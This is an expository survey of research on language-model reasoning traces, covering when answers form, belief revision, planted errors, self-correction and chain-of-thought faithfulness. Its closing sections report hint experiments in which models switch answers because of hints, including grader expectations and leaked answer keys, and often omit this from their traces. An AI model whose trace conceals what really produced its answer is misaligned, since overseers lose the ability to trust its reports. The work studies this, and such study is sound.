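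A sudden jump needn't count against reasoning. Someone adding a long column of numbers may have no idea of the total until she reaches the last few, and Ana can't know whether she will be late until she has an arrival time. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces that helped, leaving out those where the model could answer correctly without one. So in the traces they kept, the answer did take shape during the writing. This selection removed many of the easiest questions, which may explain why they found that the boundary's position depended more on the model than on question difficulty.

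They call the part of the trace after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary and cut off the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

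The part before the boundary clearly matters more, but the answer changed in 28% of runs, which is too often to say that the later text has no effect. One likely reason is that the later text restates the answer, and the model copies the altered version. The comparison is also uneven, because a model whose early numbers were wrong had no later text to correct them in.

Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after the boundary as before it. Boppana and colleagues likewise found that such words don't reliably mark when a model's view shifts. Scalena and colleagues measured only the effect on a forced answer, so they caution against concluding that the later steps are useless. Those steps might help the model judge its confidence or deal with follow-up questions.

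### When nothing seems to move

Earlier attempts to measure changes of belief during a trace had less success. In 2025, a researcher posted preliminary experiments online with five chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, none trained as reasoning models. The models answered simple arithmetic questions with three options. When forced to answer 60% to 80% of the way through a trace, they were barely more accurate than at the start. Linear probes did little better than chance until the model calculated the number that gave the answer.

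The researcher then trained probes to predict the forced answers instead, and this seemed to work. But the models favoured certain letters at certain points in the trace, and the probes had learned this pattern. Most of the effect disappeared once the researcher removed the pattern from the training data.

These null results have two possible explanations. The first is that the models may have represented more than the probes could find. The probes used one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that probes of this kind reached only 32% on R1's easier questions, where an attention probe reached 88%. The second is that the models may have needed the trace to work out the answer, so there was no early answer to find. They scored below 50% without a trace, and all but the smallest scored over 75% with one. If the second explanation is right, the null results support the view that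 the steps produce the answer.

Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied the same question using logical problems. They hoped that measuring a model's beliefs during its reasoning would separate the steps that influence the answer from those that only sound plausible. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, another forum study, describes their study as an audit by active intervention, rather than one that uses probes to read beliefs from activations. Intervention is the stronger method for identifying influential steps, because a change in a probe's prediction doesn't show which step caused it.

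### From a readable answer to a belief

Suppose that before the trace begins, a probe assigns a 90% probability to R1 choosing option B. If the probe is well calibrated, R1 will choose B in about nine out of ten such cases. That probability measures how predictable R1's answer is, not how sure R1 is of it. Someone who knows the timetable can predict what Ana will conclude before she has worked it out. Forced answering also shows that the model can already produce the answer, but people can produce an answer when pressed without having made up their minds.

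A probe may also be detecting the name a model is about to write, rather than a view about the answer. The model has to represent that name whether or not it will end up choosing it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model logic puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. A probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations at such a point with those from just before another candidate's name. The next name changed to the other candidate in 70% of cases, but the final answer almost never changed.

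This doesn't explain away the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues used an attention probe on a reasoning model answering MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option the model would mention. Even before the trace had mentioned any option, the probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 40 percentage points. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11%, so it was picking up what the model would answer rather than what was correct. But the two experiments differed in too many ways for Han and colleagues to tell why the results were reversed.

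Some studies set a low bar for commitment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, counted a model as committed once its activations gave the correct answer a probability above 30%. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, this measure agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text on 62% of steps. They report similar results for thresholds from 10% to 50%, but even 50% is closer to a leaning than to a settled belief. Their better evidence is that accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the text of steps during which this probability had stayed almost the same.

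*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which commitment begins when the model's preference for one of the possible answers becomes stable, whether or not that answer is correct. Stability matters because an early answer can disappear. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model add four-digit and six-digit numbers, and forced an answer after each step. Among traces that ended correctly, many forced answers were right before the first step. Accuracy then fell sharply and recovered only near the end. In any group, the forced answer stayed correct from the halfway point onward in at most 19% of the traces.

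Dalton doesn't conclude that the models forgot the answer, because a model forced to answer in the middle of a sum may give one of the partial results in the trace. If we stopped Ana's trace at "95 − 60 is 35", the model might include 35 in its answer even if it could have given 15:45 at the start. Forced answering can therefore underestimate what a model has available, as well as prompt it to guess.

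The early answer would be better evidence of belief if it affected what the model goes on to write. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five small models with yes-or-no questions. On three of the four tasks, probes could usually predict the answer from the last token before the trace, but they did worse on logical deduction, where writing a trace helped most. The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the final answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did.

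In one altered trace, about whether a sentence on sport was plausible, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it had been pushed towards. Other altered traces stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. So a direction that carries the early answer can shape both the steps and the conclusion, as a belief or a bias would. But Cox and colleagues pushed the model at every token of the trace, so they didn't show that its state before the trace had fixed the answer. When they repeated the test on a reasoning model, few answers changed.

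### Checking and display

A trace could still be reasoning even if the model settled on its answer early. Ana may feel sure that she will be late, do the sum anyway, and get 15:45. Her answer hasn't changed, but she now has a better reason for it. Mathematicians often believe a theorem long before they can prove it. Whether Ana's sum counts as reasoning depends on whether she would have changed her mind if it had come out at 15:25. A flat probe prediction doesn't show whether a model would have changed its answer in a similar case. Goodfire makes the related point that a model that aims only for accuracy may be rational to continue when it is already confident. The company adds that by "performative" it doesn't mean deceptive.

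Most rechecking in traces confirms what the model already had. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to classify the steps of reasoning models on mathematics problems. About 85% to 95% of rechecks found no error and changed nothing. A perfect checker would also confirm nine steps out of ten if nine out of ten were right, so this rate alone doesn't show that the checks are just for display. To judge them, we need to know what happens when the earlier step is wrong.

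The evidence is mixed. In the traces that *ReasoningFlow* (2026) analyses, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% where a check led to an explicit correction. The corrected steps were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer. Checks made after a complete answer seem to help much less. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that R1's checks at that stage fixed only five failed answers, all by changing the formatting. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a more worrying pattern, in which the trace incorporates the decisive premise and its steps are often sound, but the model keeps an answer it had already settled on.

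Several tests could separate checking from display:

| What researchers could do | If the model is checking | If the check is display |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checks of right and wrong answers | It gives up wrong answers much more often | It confirms both about equally often |
| Push the activations towards a wrong answer, then stop pushing before the check | The check restores the right answer | The text finds support for the wrong one |
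| Prevent the checks | More mistakes reach the final answer | Accuracy stays the same |
| Follow the probe's prediction when a check turns up a conflict | Confidence in the favoured answer falls | Confidence doesn't change |

Preventing a model from checking its work gives a clear result only if the model has made mistakes for the checks to catch. Long and colleagues suppressed rechecks similar to ones that had rarely found an error, which cut token use by up to 20% with about the same accuracy. This shows that many routine checks are unnecessary, but the method deliberately kept the checks most likely to find an error. Comparing right and wrong answers is more informative, and researchers can make the comparison clearer by planting the mistakes themselves.

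## Do models revise earlier premises as they reason?

Ana believes that her train leaves at 14:10 (P). She also believes that if it leaves at 14:10, it will be on the departure board by 13:50 (if P, then Q). At 13:50 she looks at the board, and the train isn't listed (not-Q). These three claims can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which one she should give up. The timetable may have changed, the board may be slow, or she may have read the arrivals board by mistake.

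The philosopher Gilbert Harman based his account of reasoning on choices of this kind. Penguin Random House describes his 1986 book *Change in View* as identifying principles of reasoning with principles for revising beliefs and intentions, not with principles of logic. Harman (1984) had already made the main case for this in *Logic and Reasoning*. He argued that reasoning is a procedure for changing one's view, which can remove beliefs as well as add them, whereas an argument consists of premises and a conclusion and is valid or invalid whatever anyone does.

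Modus ponens has no exceptions, since Q is true whenever P and "if P then Q" are, but the advice to believe Q whenever you believe both premises has many. If Q is absurd, it may be better to drop a premise. If Q is trivial, it may not be worth adding, because a finite mind that stored every consequence of its beliefs would have no room for anything else. Harman thinks that even "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs may lack the time or ability to work out the best repair, and then she should sometimes keep those beliefs but avoid reasoning from the contradiction. He thinks this is how most people should treat paradoxes.

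Harman holds that a good change of view balances conservatism, or changing as little as possible, against coherence, which depends partly on how well one's beliefs explain each other. He and his co-authors Bienkowski, Salem and Pratt argue that no simple count determines the right balance, and that the number of beliefs changed may reasonably exceed the number of new explanatory and logical links.

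Some philosophers disagree with such a sharp separation between logic and reasoning. Tanaka argues that anyone who rejects the classical rule that a contradiction implies everything should also reject Harman's position. Not all reasoning seems to be belief revision, either. For example, Ana can work out what would follow if her train were late without changing her mind about whether it is late.

An account on which reasoning only adds beliefs, like Dietrich and Staras's formal model, doesn't explain how reasoning can lead someone to give up a belief. If Ana has already inferred Q when she looks at the board, she ends up believing both Q and not-Q, and no rule in the model lets her drop either one.

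### Contract, then add

The standard formal theory of belief change is known as AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who developed it in the 1980s. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes its three operations on a belief set $K$, which contains everything that follows from what it contains. Expansion, $K + \varphi$, adds a belief without checking for conflicts. Contraction, $K \div \varphi$, removes one. Revision, $K * \varphi$, adds a belief and keeps the set consistent. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two:

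$$K * \varphi = (K \div \neg\varphi) + \varphi$$

Revision first removes whatever conflicts with the new belief, then adds it. Ana's new belief is not-Q, so she must first contract by its negation, Q. Deleting Q alone won't work, because P and "if P then Q" together imply it, so she must also give up at least one of those two.

| Ana gives up | She keeps | Her view of the train after adding not-Q |
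|---|---|---|
| P | If P then Q | It doesn't leave at 14:10 |
| If P then Q | P | It leaves at 14:10, and the board is slow |
| Both | Neither | She has no view on when it leaves |

According to *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025), the core idea behind the theory's rules is minimal change, the principle that the belief set should change as little as possible. That counts against giving up both beliefs, but to choose between the other two options, we would need to know which belief Ana holds more firmly or has better evidence for. The theory also assumes that she accepts the new belief, so it doesn't cover the case where she decides that she misread the board.

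### Revision when nothing can be deleted

A language model can't delete text it has already written. After Ana's model corrects 15:25 to 15:45, both times stay in its input, so it can revise the premise only by giving 15:45 more weight in later forward passes.

People who write in ink are in a similar position. Ana can cross out a figure in her notebook, but it stays legible, and crossing it out matters only because she then ignores it. "Wait, that's wrong" works the same way if the model's later passes ignore the rejected figure. To test this, we could let the model finish its correction, change the rejected 15:25 to another wrong time, and see whether anything it writes afterwards changes. If the later passes ignore the rejected time, nothing should change.

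A full revision also has to withdraw whatever depended on the mistake. A model that withdraws 15:25 must also withdraw "That is before 15:30". In the 1970s, AI researchers built programs for this, called truth maintenance systems, which recorded the justification for each belief. A trace records justifications only through words like "so", and the model must work out again which statements depended on which.

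Sometimes a reasoner should give up a claim without accepting its opposite. Suppose a colleague tells Ana that the meeting has moved to 16:00, then says he was thinking of a different meeting. Ana no longer has a reason to believe the new time, but she hasn't learned that it is wrong. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) examines how models handle withdrawn evidence. In a trace, the withdrawn evidence stays in the text, and only a later remark cancels it.

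What revision requires also depends on where the premise came from:

- **A slip in the trace.** The evidence against it is usually already in the context. Ana's question says 95 minutes, so the model can redo the conversion.
- **A premise from the user.** If Ana writes that the journey takes 95 minutes but pastes in a timetable that gives 105, the model has to judge which source to trust, or ask her. It may also be right to keep a premise it takes to be false, if she only wants to know what would follow.
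- **Something stored in the weights.** The weights don't change during a conversation. If the model learned an old departure time in training and Ana supplies a new one, the most it can do is let the new one prevail in this context. The next user may get the old time again.

A trace can contain two incompatible claims without any sign that the model detected the conflict. The grading instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026) count such cases separately from backtracking, where the model explicitly recognises an error and changes direction.

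### Planting errors in a trace

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted mistakes into models' reasoning to see how the models would respond. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Some changes altered a number or an arithmetic operation. Others were verbal, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. The model could then follow the error to a wrong answer, openly correct it, or continue to the right answer as if the error weren't there, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass.

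The table shows how often three models with 7 to 9 billion weights followed the error. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The first two models followed errors more often on tasks they found harder. To check whether the kind of error explained this, Jia and Mu also changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems. Gemma followed those errors 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% on school mathematics. The size of the change hardly mattered. This fits the earlier finding that a trace matters most when a model can't reach the answer without it. On easy problems, the model can work out the answer again from the question,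 regardless of what is in the trace.

DeepSeek's model, the only reasoning model of the three, followed far fewer of the planted errors. Jia and Mu attribute this to its training, which seems plausible. But they planted the errors in steps that the model wrote after its thinking section, so it may already have reached the answer by then.

The balance between open correction and silent bypass is much less certain. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge Gemma's traces, and it labeled 27% as open corrections and 45% as silent bypasses. But depending on how they worded its instructions, it labeled anywhere from 4% to 89% of the continuations that hadn't followed the error as bypasses. Two human annotators, who agreed with each other on almost every case, found fewer open corrections than the judge did.

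Silent bypass may be a reasonable response, even though it looks like the opposite of revision. A model can only give up a claim it has accepted, and here the researchers wrote the claim. If the model still accepts the correct figure, it has nothing to revise. If it accepted the false step and then dropped it without comment, it made a revision the reader can't see. The text alone doesn't show which of these happened. Jia and Mu could partly predict from Gemma's activations which of the three responses it would give, but pushing the activations along the directions used for prediction mostly failed to change its behaviour.

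In an earlier study, *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B had written for math word problems, then separated open from silent recoveries by hand. All three models recovered more often when a number was too large by 101 than by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while Claude's silent recoveries rose sharply and its open ones fell slightly. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

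Their last experiment, which tested only GPT-4, is more relevant to text that can't be deleted. They planted three kinds of error: a number copied wrongly from earlier in the text, a wrong result in a new calculation, and a wrong result that appeared again later in the trace. GPT-4 recovered most often from the copying errors, where the right number was still available earlier in the text, and least often from the repeated ones. Repetition seems to make an error harder to correct, even though it adds no evidence for the result. Ana wouldn't have more reason to trust 15:25 because she had copied it onto a second page.

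### Why models used to miss their own mistakes

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning. According to Jia and Mu, researchers asked a model to review its answer in a follow-up message, and this didn't reliably help without outside feedback. The finding was a fair description of models at the time, but it didn't show whether they lacked the knowledge to find their mistakes or had it and failed to use it.

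Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. Asked for 1 + 1, a model might find "The answer is 3" at the start of its own reply, or in the user's message. If it corrects the user but not itself, it doesn't lack the knowledge. Tsui called the gap a blind spot and measured it as follows:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the same error in the user's message}}$$

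A model would score 1 if it always corrected the user and never itself, and 0 if it did equally well in both cases. Fourteen open non-reasoning models averaged 0.645.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a model usually ends its turn after "The answer is 3", whereas a user's message calls for a reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from that of its position in the conversation. The size of the gap is also specific to planted errors. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, possibly because they lacked the knowledge to catch the rest.

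Even so, the models already had much of the ability to correct these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, close to the reasoning model R1's 91%. Boppana and colleagues found that a "Wait" in a trace is poor evidence that the model's view changed at that moment, but here adding the word helped bring about a change.

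Tsui traces the gap to training data. In ordinary datasets for training assistants, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though the tests were mostly mathematical and almost none of the examples were. The reasoning models Tsui tested had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

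So the 2023 result no longer describes models trained to write long traces. The change was partly in what the models did after writing a mistake, and less in what they knew. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) raises the remaining question of why producing a token makes its error harder to detect.

The models' second attempts are much more often right, so they can't have learned only to write "Wait" and try again. But to count as revising for a reason, a model should reject a claim because something counts against it, and keep it if nothing does. Tsui tested only errors, so a model that abandoned correct steps just as readily would also do well on the test.

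### Backtracking in long traces

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (*The Shape of Overthinking*, 2026) studied reversals that no researcher had planted. They collected 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME competition problems. The same model, with its thinking mode off, then scored each line for how strongly it retracted or reconsidered something earlier.

One of their traces contains a choice much like Ana's at the departure board. The model was solving for numbers whose fourth power plus one is divisible by 17². Its algebra led to an equation with no solution, but it then cited Hensel's lemma, a theorem that guarantees a solution in such cases. It rejected its earlier result and concluded that the mistake must be in its expansion of (2 + 17t)⁴ + 1, where it had indeed written −16 instead of −17. A system that only added conclusions to its premises couldn't have gone back to correct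 an earlier step. The trace still ended with a wrong answer, 134 instead of 110.

At a moderate threshold, over 90% of both correct and incorrect traces contained a reversal, so containing one is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. The timing of reversals is more informative. On the 2024 problems, the first reversal typically came after about 2,000 words in correct traces and 3,000 in incorrect ones. In the last twentieth of a trace, 4% to 5% of lines were reversals if the answer was correct, and 21% to 25% if it was wrong. Incorrect traces also had more than twice as many clusters of reversals.

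We would expect an early, isolated repair from someone who notices a mistake and fixes it. A cluster of repairs near the end looks more like someone who keeps finding contradictions without finding their source. These are only correlations, though, and harder problems could produce both more reversals and more wrong answers.

Models can also change their answers without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons through a series of internal steps instead of written ones. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three steps, then changed to another for at least three and kept it. The answer it abandoned was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question (72% of reversals, against 25% by chance). This suggests a shift away from superficial matches, though the model moved to the correct answer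 in just 52% of reversals.

### Premises that contradict each other

In these cases, the model could check its mistake against something it had good reason to trust. A contradiction among the premises themselves is different, because nothing in the problem need show which premise is wrong. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open-weight models on problems like this one, with random labels in place of the letters:

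> If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F. A holds. C is false. Is F true?

The model had to say whether a statement, C, was True, False or Indeterminate. The premises implied both C and its negation, and Islam and colleagues counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Seven models trained to follow instructions and give short answers scored between 0% and 0.3%, nearly always following the chain to "True". Nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The same seven instruction-trained models scored perfectly on consistent chains of 128 steps, so the length of the chains wasn't the difficulty.

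The instructions limited models to the rules provided but didn't cover what to do if the rules conflicted. Classical logic doesn't help, since contradictory premises imply both F and its opposite. The formal theory of revision helps explain why "Indeterminate" is a sensible answer. If you give up "C is false", F is true, but if you give up A or one of the first two rules, F could be true or false. Someone who hasn't chosen between these repairs should have no view about F. But a model that answers "True" may have given up "C is false", so the answer alone doesn't show that it missed the conflict. Asking the model whether the premises are consistent would test that better.

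The position of "C is false" also affected some models' answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered "Indeterminate" 90% of the time when the sentence came after the chain and 55% when it came before. Two larger reasoning models showed the opposite pattern. The order of the premises doesn't affect whether they are consistent, though a reader might reasonably take a late denial as a correction. All sixteen models were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

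A small model can do better with a tool. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion weights that can send statements to a program that checks whether they could all be true. In one problem, with twelve facts and twelve rules about seven people, the model added the claim in question to the premises and found that they couldn't all be true. It then added the claim's negation instead and got the same result. Since either the claim or its negation must be true, the premises had to contradict each other, and the model confirmed this by checking them alone. The program can't choose which premise to give up, so the model still had to do that itself.

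### Do norms of revision apply to models?

A language model that keeps contradictory premises is reasoning badly only if the norms of rationality apply to it. They don't apply to a thermostat, which is faulty but not irrational when it shows the wrong temperature. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of these norms, from being arational, which means not being subject to them. They argue that whether the norms apply to a language model depends on how developers trained it.

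Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a belief is defective if it is false. Imagining something false, such as that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, isn't defective. A model trained only to predict text has internal states that work properly if they help it match the text. Even if those states represent the world, being false doesn't make them defective. So they aren't beliefs, and a norm against contradictory beliefs doesn't apply to them. But developers often train models further and reward truthful answers, which Hofweber and colleagues think can make truth part of what the internal states are for. In that case, the model ought to avoid contradictory beliefs, because they can't all be true.

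They extend the argument to degrees of belief. If $as(p)$ is the probability that the model answers "Is it the case that p?" with some form of yes, and $ds(p)$ the probability of some form of no, its credence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model says yes with probability 0.6, no with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues accept that this method measures only the beliefs a model reveals, and would fail for a model that lies. For any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is closer to the truth whatever the world is like. So a model that aims at truth ought to have credences that obey those laws.

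One objection, which they raise themselves, is that human raters reward answers they believe rather than answers that are true. This applies less to reasoning models like R1-Zero, whose reward depended partly on whether the final answer was correct. Another objection is that training text is full of contradictions, so when a model contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is failing to be coherent or succeeding at matching its data.

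They don't think that norms of revision apply to present models, even truthful ones. They consider Bayesian updating, a rule for changing credences in response to evidence, and doubt that anything counts as evidence for a language model. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training or editing it, and the resulting beliefs ought to be coherent, but the change isn't the model's response to a reason.

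This is convincing for changes to the weights but much less so for conversations. Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them. If Ana writes that her train now leaves at 14:20 instead of 14:10, her message seems to be evidence of the same kind. The model reads it and, if all goes well, stops using the old time without anyone editing the model. They could reply that accepting a claim for one conversation isn't believing it, but that would be a doubt about whether the model has beliefs, not about whether it gets evidence.

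The norm also needn't be Bayesian. Harman argued that finite creatures can work with probabilities only in special cases, but he still thought they could change their minds in better or worse ways. Hofweber and colleagues report from related experiments that current methods of updating models fall far short of an ideal Bayesian agent, but they distinguish falling short of a norm from being exempt from it. If Ana's model accepted the new departure time and still told her that she would arrive at 15:45, we could call that irrational.

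## Does the trace show what produced the answer?

Researchers can rewrite a model's trace, plant errors in it or read the activations behind it, but Ana has only the text. It ends with an arrival time of 15:45 and the conclusion that she will be late. She may want to know whether those lines are why the model told her she would be late. If she had told the model that she was bound to miss the meeting, for instance, that remark could be the reason instead.

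### Faithful, plausible and correct

A trace is faithful if it shows the process that produced the answer, plausible if readers find it convincing, and correct if its steps are true and follow from one another. If Ana's remark settled the answer, the trace about her train is unfaithful, even though it is plausible and reaches the right result once the model has fixed the conversion. In that case, "She expects to be late, so I'll say she will be" would have been a faithful trace, despite its bad reasoning.

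In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they guided the decision. It doesn't have to cover every computation in the network. They derive four requirements from this definition. Each step should make a difference, so that negating it could change the answer. The answer should depend on the steps themselves, not on something that merely occurs alongside them. The trace should include every critical cause. Finally, the steps should meet the standards of good reasoning.

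The last requirement fits badly with the others. If a model gets the wrong arrival time because it treats an hour as 80 minutes, a faithful trace has to contain that mistake. Barez and colleagues accept that a model can reason incorrectly and say the requirement isn't strict, but they also list it among jointly necessary conditions. It seems clearer to treat good reasoning as a separate virtue from faithfulness.

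### Prompt, trace and answer

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) treat faithfulness as a matter of how information gets from the prompt $P$ to the answer $A$. Reasoning is faithful if everything that matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the trace $C$ ($P \to C \to A$), and unfaithful if some of it reaches the answer directly ($P \to A$). The direct route is always available in a transformer, because attention lets the model use the prompt as well as the trace when it generates the answer.

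They propose three properties that a faithful trace should have:

- **Sufficiency:** $H(A \mid C)$ is low. $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty, so someone who has read the trace should have little doubt about the answer.
- **Completeness:** $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$. This is how much more the prompt would tell you about the answer once you had read the trace.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

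The first two properties are related. What you can still learn about an answer can't exceed your remaining uncertainty about it, so $I(P; A \mid C) \le H(A \mid C)$. Ana's trace ends with "That is too late", which leaves almost no doubt about the answer, so the trace is both sufficient and complete even if her remark alone produced the answer. Only a test of necessity could reveal that. If researchers changed the arithmetic so that the train arrived at 15:25, and the model still told her she would be late, that would show the arithmetic wasn't producing the answer.

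A trace could also have all three properties and still mislead Ana. Her remark might have affected the trace itself, by making the model look for a calculation that ends in lateness. The answer would then depend on the trace, and all the information would pass through it, but Ana couldn't learn from the trace that her remark had shaped it. The three properties concern whether the answer depends on the trace, so they don't guarantee that a reader can tell from the trace what influenced it.

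To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model read the trace and predict the answer. For the other properties, they either block attention to part of the text or calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token. If $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ are the total sensitivities to the tokens of the prompt, the trace and the answer, the strength of the shortcut is the prompt's share:

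$$\frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

They checked the measures on cases where two models had changed their answers because of a hint in the question. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases, and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. The measures based on entropy and sensitivity also ranked Qwen as more faithful, but the measure based on blocking access to the trace ranked the distilled model higher. A comparison of two models is a weak test, and researchers dispute whether acknowledging a hint is the right standard.

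### Reading a trace and changing it

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, separate two ways to judge a trace. One can check whether its steps are consistent with each other and with the answer, or intervene on a step and see whether the answer follows. They trained small transformers on lines like this, in which numbers wrap around at 97, so that −1 becomes 96:

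> 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The line is consistent, but a model could print it whether it calculated 96 from the middle step or directly from the first one. If the researchers change 18 to 30, a model that uses the middle step should answer 11, while one that skips it should still answer 96.

When the training data contained no errors, the models learned to use the middle step, although calculating from the original expression would also have fitted the data perfectly. Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a bias in training towards simpler rules, since the middle step leaves only one operation to do. They then replaced the number in some of the middle steps with a random one. The models still used the step when the error rate was below a certain threshold, but above it they learned to ignore the step and calculate from the original expression. So a model can learn to write steps it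 doesn't use simply because such steps were unreliable in its training data, without any pressure to conceal anything. The models were tiny and had only one step to skip, though, so we can't infer much about large models from the threshold itself.

Interventions are harder to interpret in large models. In an example from Barez and colleagues, deleting "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace about the square root of 144 doesn't change the answer, which they take to show that the step had little effect. But networks often have several routes to the same result, and blocking one can cause the network to use another. The deleted step may have mattered in the original run even though the model could manage without it. Barez and colleagues also note the opposite risk, that an edited trace may be so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaves unpredictably and its answer changes even if the step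 had no special role.

### Planting a hint

Hint experiments test this without editing the trace. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they assume the hint caused the switch and check whether the trace mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one experiment, they arranged the options in a prompt's worked examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the new question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues instead cut traces short,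 paraphrased them and added mistakes. How much the answer depended on the trace varied widely from task to task.

These models were not trained to write long traces. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models that were. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

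Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. In 10,276 of about 36,000 runs with a hint, the model switched to the wrong answer the hint suggested. The table shows how often the models acknowledged each kind of hint in those runs, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
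|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

A sixth hint, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list, changed too few answers to compare. Young found that models acknowledged hints least often when they involved social pressure and most often when they involved breaking or gaming the rules. He had expected models to acknowledge subtle hints less often than blatant ones. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Models may be more likely to mention a hint that looks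 suspicious than one that looks like ordinary help.

The average across the twelve models was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement could explain the difference.

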